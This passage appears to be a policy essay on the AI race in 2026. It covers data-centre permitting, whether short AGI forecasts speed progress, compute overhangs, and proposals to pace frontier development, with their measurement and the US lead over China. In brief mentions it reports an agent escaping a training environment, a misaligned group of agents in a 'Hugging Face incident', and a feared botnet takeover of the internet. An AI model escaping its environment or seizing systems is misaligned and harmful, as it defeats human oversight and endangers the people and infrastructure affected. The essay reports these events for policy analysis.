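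Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. PYMNTS reports that wholesale electricity prices in some regions had risen by as much as 267% in five years, although data centres were not the only possible cause. Towns with an organised opposition are more likely to hold a vote, so the votes aren't a reliable measure of national opinion. But they show that federal officials can't remove every delay by rewriting federal permits, because towns and counties still control most decisions about land. Even Trump's December order asked Congress to leave states most of their authority over data centres. Federal land is attractive partly because local zoning rules generally don't apply there.

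### Britain's route through planning law

Britain has also tried to speed up data centres, but without declaring an emergency. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government promised "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning decisions and better access to power. Developers of large data centres can ask to use a national planning system that Parliament created in 2008 for projects such as airports and power stations. Under that system, a minister decides instead of the local council. Inspectors have up to six months to examine the project and hear objections, then three months to make a recommendation, and the minister has another three to decide.

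As in the United States, the process moves decisions away from local government. But the public examination comes before the decision, and the timetable is fixed, so developers know roughly how long a decision will take.

British ministers also cut corners when they approved a data centre near Iver, west of London, in 2025, after the local council had refused it. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the approval was unlawful because ministers had not made sure that the developer would carry out promised environmental measures. The case stopped the project before it was built, whereas the Campbell plant in Michigan was still under orders to stay open two months after the Department of Energy had lost in court.

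## Does racing on short timelines make them shorter?

A forecast of early AGI could help bring AGI about. If officials expect AGI soon and grant permits for data centres faster, companies build more of them, and the extra computing power speeds up research. Critics of racing think something similar happens throughout the industry, so that acting on short timelines makes them shorter. They are probably right, but the best evidence shows only that one company's release hurries its rivals. It is harder to show that forecasts have the same effect, or to say whether the effect amounts to weeks or years.

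### The loop and its multiplier

The proposed loop has four links, and each needs its own evidence:

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A forecast of early AGI attracts money and talent | People who moved because of the forecast and would not have moved for ordinary profits |
| Money and talent buy computing power and research | More chips and new ideas, not just higher prices and salaries |
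| Computing power and research raise capabilities | Gains above the existing trend that nothing else explains |
| Rivals and investors shorten their own forecasts | Changes of plan that follow a release and mention it |

Let *k* be the number of years by which AGI really moves forward when people cut one year from their forecasts. If they notice the change and cut their forecasts by another *k* years, AGI moves forward by a further *k*², and so on. For *k* below 1, the cuts add up to

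1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, an initial one-year cut to people's timelines grows to about 1.4 years. If they made the first cut because they had learned that AGI really was a year nearer, it would arrive about 1.4 years earlier than they used to think. If they made it only because of hype, AGI would still arrive about 0.4 years earlier, making their false forecast partly true.

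A second invented example shows where a value like 0.3 might come from. Suppose AGI is five years away at the current pace, and a one-year cut in forecasts attracts enough money to speed up progress by 10%. If new data centres take two years to open, only the last three years of work go faster, and AGI arrives about three months sooner. That makes *k* about 0.27. If AGI were only three years away, the same money would bring it forward by about one month. So *k* tends to shrink as AGI gets closer, unless companies can redirect computing power they already have.

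*k* would be large if investors had plenty of spare money, chip factories had spare capacity and progress depended mainly on spending. It would be close to zero if companies were already spending as fast as they could, or if progress depended on an idea that more money wouldn't produce any sooner.

Expecting AI progress to be slow can also slow it down. In 1973 a pessimistic report by the mathematician James Lighthill helped persuade the British government to stop funding most of the country's AI research.

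### Do forecasts attract the money?

Some executives say it does. In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was the "core investment logic" behind the industry's capital spending, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon admitted that revenue from AI couldn't yet support the spending. Google alone was spending about $200 billion that year on AI data centres and equipment. Researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI told the same conference that recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028.

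Companies may have reasons other than a forecast for such spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's capital spending of $44.9 billion exceeded the cash from its operations by $5.9 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌，认输了？* (2026). Its existing businesses therefore covered about 87% of the spending. The article also cites the investor Gavin Baker, who sees no evidence of overinvestment because the prices of old AI chips have been rising. Those prices suggest that customers want the computing power now, whatever they think about AGI.

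OpenAI's Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better models lead to better products, which bring in more demand and more learning, which help OpenAI improve its models. This sales-driven loop could accelerate progress even if everyone involved thought AGI was 50 years off.

To separate the two motives, we need cases where a company gave up profit because of what it expected AI to become. Google may be an example. In an interview covered in 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that DeepMind had enough computing power. He called staying at the frontier non-negotiable, partly because the best current model helps to build the next one. But he also thought that AI improving itself without humans was still a long way off. Google's expectations about AI evidently influence its spending,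 but they don't necessarily include AGI by 2028.

Two well-known forecasts offer a more direct test. After publishing *Situational Awareness* in 2024, Aschenbrenner raised money for an investment fund based on its ideas, and the Wall Street Journal reported a year later that it managed more than $1.5 billion. The forecast clearly attracted money, but a fund that buys shares on the stock market mostly pays other investors, so little of its money goes directly into building AI. The essays also came out five months before the US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. They may have influenced the commissioners, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Congress hasn't created the project.

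*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was meant as a warning. In one of its two endings, the race with China leads to human extinction. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May that he had read it and was worried about the dangers. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which is the main argument for racing.

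### How releases hurry rivals

The evidence is stronger for the effect of a working product. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. By April 2022, Huawei, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, Google and a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia had all announced larger models. Language models had been growing before GPT-3, so some of this would have happened anyway. But competitors could see from GPT-3 that a very expensive model could do things smaller ones couldn't, and they could act on that without any view about AGI.

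Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude in 2022 gives some idea of how much a single release matters. If Anthropic had put Claude on sale that summer, it might have set off the rush that ChatGPT started in November, in which case holding it back delayed the rush by a few months. The decision may also have delayed nothing. OpenAI was already selling developers access to models much like the one behind ChatGPT, but the public barely noticed them, and it took ChatGPT's free and simple chat window to start the rush.

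Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-documented case. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had been reluctant to release its own chatbot, LaMDA, to the public. It announced a version called Bard in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs in April. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, wanted such a reaction. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

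This certainly led Google to release a product sooner. Its effect on the arrival of AGI is less clear, since Bard made public an ability that Google already had. The merger probably mattered more, because it pooled researchers and chips previously split between two teams.

Later, Google and OpenAI each put pressure on the other. 肖 (2026) recalls in *谷歌AI人事动荡* that Google's progress once pushed OpenAI into an emergency response of its own. By summer 2026, Google was behind again. It had postponed Gemini 4 twice and missed two release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google moved Hassabis from running DeepMind to chairman, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of daily operations, and told the laboratory to concentrate on its weak points.

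That reorganisation also helped create another competitor. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to use AI to solve problems in machine learning and other fields. Google's parent company is an investor, and Google supplies the computing power.

The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 was more mixed. The Chinese company had released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model and seemed to have needed far fewer chips. Investors sold chip shares, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. So investors at first took evidence of faster progress as a reason to expect less spending. On the same day, Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. Microsoft and Meta kept to their plans to spend about $80 billion and at least $60 billion respectively, but they had announced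 those plans before the crash, so DeepSeek can't have caused them.

Companies pick up each other's methods as well as their deadlines. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in late 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around that time on three of its four measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out in a comment on METR's study of Anthropic that the change in 2024 was really a doubling of OpenAI's pace. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. On this reading, Anthropic sped up mainly because it had learned to do what OpenAI was already doing.

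Newcomers can also learn a great deal from published work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These results may not hold for models thousands of times larger, but if they roughly do, a company that enters the race late can avoid much of what the leaders spent.

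### Does more money produce faster progress?

Google's recovery in the autumn of 2026 supports the middle of the loop. After falling behind, Google put more resources into its models and got a better one. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on Google's own capabilities index, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also reports that AI had not significantly accelerated research and development as a whole.

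Kavukcuoglu complicated that account in November by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported. AI that speeds up AI research creates a second loop that doesn't depend on forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides that loop into stages: more capable AI does more research, the research adds to the total effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Anthropic has already roughly doubled its speed of progress without running short of computing power for experiments, although Davidson thinks it still might. If that loop becomes strong, investors' beliefs will matter much less.

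OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In November 2026 the company published scores for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lower scores are better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

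The timing of the sharp bend in OpenAI's perplexity graph makes it hard to attribute to the enormous sums invested in AI since ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though money was already pouring in. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the bend is a product of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

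The commenter gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. By then it also had far more computing power than it had been able to use. gw doesn't insist that this is true, only that other explanations have to be better than this one.

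### The unused-compute argument

If gw is right, OpenAI has provided an example of something it warned about in 2023. In a February post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power that exists but that developers aren't yet using to build more capable AI.

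Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, but developers stop training larger models for three years. When they resume, they can use eight times as much computing power in a single step. If they had continued, they would have taken three smaller steps, with a year to study the result of each. Racing would then bring AGI sooner but make its arrival safer, because there would be less unused computing power available for a sudden jump.

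This is the best reply to the charge that developers who race are only using up the time that remains. Amodei's September 2026 essay gives it some support. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If a year of delay is worth more late in AI development than early on, it could be wise to go faster early in exchange for going slower later.

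But the argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate whatever OpenAI does. A year after the post, Altman was reportedly trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip supply. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he told critics of the idea they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write articles about why it would fail. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions* describes a plan, known as Tigris, to create another major chipmaker in an industry prone to bottlenecks. Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objects that, on Altman's own reasoning, a larger chip supply makes the transition to AGI more dangerous.

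OpenAI could answer that only idle chips create an overhang, and that it has none. The rest of the industry seems to have none at present either. Pichai said in the same interview that every company wished it had twice as much computing power as it had planned for, and that customers would find it extremely difficult to get any for 2027.

Chips that serve customers today can be switched to AI research later. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which is designed to run finished models. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) treats it as a sign that Altman saw early how much computing power would matter. Suppose a company has enough such chips to run 100,000 copies of a model for its customers, and its next model can do the work of an AI researcher. By moving half the chips to research, the company could gain 50,000 researchers almost immediately. The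 more chips it has at that point, the faster the takeoff could be, even if none had ever been idle.

So OpenAI's expansion doesn't fit its 2023 argument well. Using existing chips promptly may prevent a sudden jump in capabilities, but paying for many more brings AGI closer and gives it more chips to run on when it arrives. The expansion makes more sense as a way to serve customers and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI may have changed its mind about overhangs since 2023, but then it can't use them to justify its speed.

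### Warnings that speed up the race

People who warn that AGI is near usually want everyone to be more careful, but some listeners may respond by trying to build it first. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed the irony, and he exaggerated if he meant it literally. But fear of Google's AI did lead Musk to help found OpenAI as a competitor.

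Recent warnings have changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz said METR's report on Anthropic moved "many towards shorter timelines", and Davidson was one of them. The AI Futures Project had already announced that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of tests on new models. But these forecasters mostly want AI to slow down, and they don't control much money. The loop depends on how investors, executives and officials react.

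An investor who truly expected AI to outperform most people within a few years would have good reason to be afraid as well as eager to profit. But many investors probably hear "short timelines" as a prediction that AI companies' revenue will grow very fast. That prospect is enough to attract their money, but they largely expect it already, so a warning about short timelines may do limited harm by attracting more investment.

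The multiplier helps to compare the harm of publishing a warning with the possible benefit. Suppose a warning cuts investors' forecasts by a tenth of a year. With *k* at 0.3, their reaction would bring AGI forward by about two weeks. The warning would still be well worth publishing if it led to a law that delayed dangerous systems by two months. If it had no effect on governments, it would only bring AGI forward.

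Companies face a similar choice when they publish evidence of their own progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's pretraining scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them anyway because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Rivals can evidently copy each other's openness as well as their speed, since Anthropic released its own curve within two weeks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described that release as "responding in kind".

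Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier, when it told METR that it was removing confidential information from the report on its research "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removals may have kept useful technical details from its rivals. But the report still included its main finding about the speed-up, the part most likely to persuade an investor or a competitor to hurry.

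## Can short timelines justify slowing down instead?

In 2026 several people building AI began to cite the approach of AGI as a reason to slow down. They thought AI would soon take over much of AI research and that safety work would then fall behind. Most of them still want their own country to stay ahead, so they accept part of the argument for racing.

### The July statement

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which later reached 1,171 signatures. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

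The signers included Amodei, Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

Stan points out that the signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so yet, which made the statement easier to sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today can still want that option, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for using it. But short timelines make it urgent to start creating the option, because governments would need time to agree on what to measure and how to check it.

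The signers also accepted much of the case for racing, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes even an extra year or two of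 alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

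Faster progress can strengthen the case for slowing down. Suppose there is a period in which models are advanced enough to be worth studying but can't yet cause a catastrophe. If that period would last 18 months at the old pace, it lasts only nine at twice that pace, and METR thinks Anthropic has sped up by roughly that much. Halving the new pace would only restore the original 18 months. This helps explain how Amodei can call for a slowdown and also promise that progress "will still seem fast".

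However, next year's models will probably be even more informative than this year's, so his reason for not slowing down in 2023 could be a reason to wait again. His answer depends on the danger being close. Another year is too long to wait if a catastrophic swarm is six to twelve months away, but he presents that forecast as a worry and not as the result of a calculation.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

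1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get access like an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
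3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second more credible, because an evaluator inside a company could see whether it had slowed down. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators.

The third step is the vaguest, and some critics think it should come much earlier. Responding to Amodei's June proposals, the Toda Peace Institute argued that if the risks are as large as he describes, coordination has to extend beyond a group of democracies. It called for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next major advance in capability, and for an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

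### What a six-week delay buys

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In it, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve Anthropic's alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

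Anthropic had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

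Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay pushes that date back by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. This is equivalent to a 5% to 7% slowdown over the six weeks. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of better security, which could matter more than a few days if it prevents a theft.

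The waiting period could have a larger effect than the training delay, though it sounds more modest. Anthropic could let customers use a new model immediately but would have to wait two weeks before using it to develop the next one. The wait would repeat with each new model, so the delays would add up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

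Amodei wants Congress to make such waits compulsory, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, as one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. The others are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a broader effort to pace the frontier. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

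### The White House Accord

The Trump administration had already responded differently to the summer's incidents. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

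Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for biological, chemical and hacking risks, and makes sure that models don't break into other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
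- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. A strict auditor might slow a company down by finding problems that take time to fix, but the accord is voluntary and adds no new regulations. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit make catastrophe less likely but leave companies with the same reason to hurry.

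A short timeline gives supporters of the accord one good argument. Companies can start following a voluntary agreement immediately, while Congress might spend years on a law and pass it too late. But the companies that most need an outside check are also the least likely to keep a promise to slow down when there is no penalty for breaking it.

The signatories interpreted the document differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That morning, Trump had vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

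The accord does leave room for stronger measures. It mentions that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Altman later cited that agreement as a basis for discussing limits on AI itself, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to say what it would limit. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments, Outlook Business reported. In October Altman took employees through three proposals for pacing AI. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

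Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay, suggesting that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

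In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two statements are compatible because a limit on capability doesn't restrict how fast companies approach it. If the first limit were a year away, companies could race towards it for a year. They would have to slow down only if their safeguards weren't ready when they got there.

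OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from being left behind. In September, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

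### Can anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which underlies the pretraining scores it published in November. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to perplexity because it leaves out reinforcement learning. In that later stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. That stage can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity score.

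Faisal (2026) gives Kaplan's main examples in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had pretraining losses of about 0.902 to 0.904 (lower is better), but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

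Kaplan also thinks that a limit on pretraining alone would be easy to game. Companies could train smaller models and then use more reinforcement learning, which might make the models less safe. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised the more basic problem that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit set years ahead would therefore be a guess about what models could do when they reached it.

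These objections apply most strongly to a rule based only on perplexity, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it reflects improvements in how efficiently companies use their chips. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A law that covered only training runs above that size would have missed them. Cotra, who now works at METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around.

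Kaplan would replace the single score with three measures: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. These measures are closer to the dangers people want to prevent, but they are harder to obtain, as METR had found when it tried to estimate the research speedup at Anthropic.

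### A slowdown or a pause?

People who agree that AI may soon automate its own development now recommend very different policies:

| | What should happen now | What to do about China |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down through waiting periods and legal limits, but don't pause | Stay ahead, restrict chip exports and seek safety agreements |
| Altman and Brockman | Keep building, up to limits that developers agree on | Seek safety standards that all countries share |
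| AI Futures Project | Pause AI research as soon as possible | Negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if China insists on racing |
| Trump and Sacks | Press ahead and let companies police themselves | Keep American AI dominant, with a hotline for incidents |

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks reaching a very small risk will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes a slowdown within the United States isn't enough.

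The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

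Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what the law should restrict. Amodei would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects bitter arguments over individual models, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials could apply that limit without first proving that a particular model was dangerous. But it would slow safe research too, and more efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

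### What delay costs

Slowing down would postpone the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. OpenAI mentions new treatments, faster scientific discovery and better defences against hackers. If they are right, a delay would lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented.

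Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay would cause 20 million deaths, roughly a third of the world's annual total, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would then save lives on average if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would save an expected 80 million lives, four times as many as the delay would kill. But if the risk was only 0.1%, even eliminating it would save just 8 million expected lives, and the delay would do more harm than good.

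The case for delay is stronger if we count future generations, but it disappears if extra time wouldn't improve safety. People who stress the benefits lost by waiting and people who stress the danger may therefore value lives in the same way and disagree only about how large the risk is or how much safety research can achieve.

The harm from slowing down also depends on how developers do it. Under a waiting period, a hospital could use a new model while its developer was still barred from using it to build the next one, whereas a paused launch would keep the model from the hospital too. If Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably doesn't postpone cures by much longer, so a critic can't easily argue both that the delay achieves almost nothing and that it will cause many deaths.

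### A weaker argument for racing

Amodei's case for pacing keeps most of the argument for racing. He still thinks powerful AI is near, that many others can build it, that it matters who gets there first and that democracies would use it better than autocracies. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power. But Amodei has changed his view of the fifth premise, that the extra speed is worth the lost safety work.

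Under the original argument, a country should develop AI as fast as it can, whereas under Amodei's version it should go only as fast as it must to stay ahead. These policies differ greatly when the country has a long lead, but hardly at all when a rival is close behind. Even the AI Futures Project's fallback, if negotiations fail, is to resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China". Abandoning racing completely would mean stopping regardless of what China did.

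A shared limit on the pace of AI development would also suit the leading company. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That could reassure Anthropic's investors, but a company in third place might see it as a plan to keep it there. The rule could still be a good one, but such suspicion helps explain why agreement is difficult.

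### How much of its lead could the United States spend?

If China keeps advancing at its present pace, the United States can delay by no more than its lead before China catches up. With a six-month lead, the United States could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, since either would put it six months behind its old schedule.

The United States could gain more time if China slowed down too. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *f* the new American pace as a fraction of the old one, and *g* the new Chinese pace as a fraction of the old American one. The lead shrinks by *g* − *f* each month, so it lasts for *L*/(*g* − *f*) months. During that time, the United States falls behind its old schedule by

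(1 − *f*)*L*/(*g* − *f*).

The table applies this to a six-month lead and an American slowdown to half speed. It assumes China would otherwise advance as fast as the United States does now.

| China's pace | Delay if the United States spends its whole lead | Delay if it keeps two months in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60% | 30 months | 20 months |
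| 50% | No limit | No limit |

Amodei's "extra year or two" is therefore hard to reach with a six-month lead unless China also slows down considerably. That helps explain why he combines pacing with restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to help restrain China, and he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

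China might also slow down without new restrictions. If its laboratories rely heavily on copying American methods, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. But a visible slowdown could encourage China to invest more in the hope of overtaking, and the American lead would then disappear sooner.

Besides its lead in models, the United States has far more computing power than China. It could let China come close in published models while keeping that advantage, then speed up again if China tried to pass it. This would be risky during a fast takeoff, when a few weeks could matter and officials might not learn of a Chinese breakthrough in time. It would also fail if China stole the best American model. Time spent on security, one of the main purposes of Anthropic's delay, could therefore protect more of the lead than it uses up.
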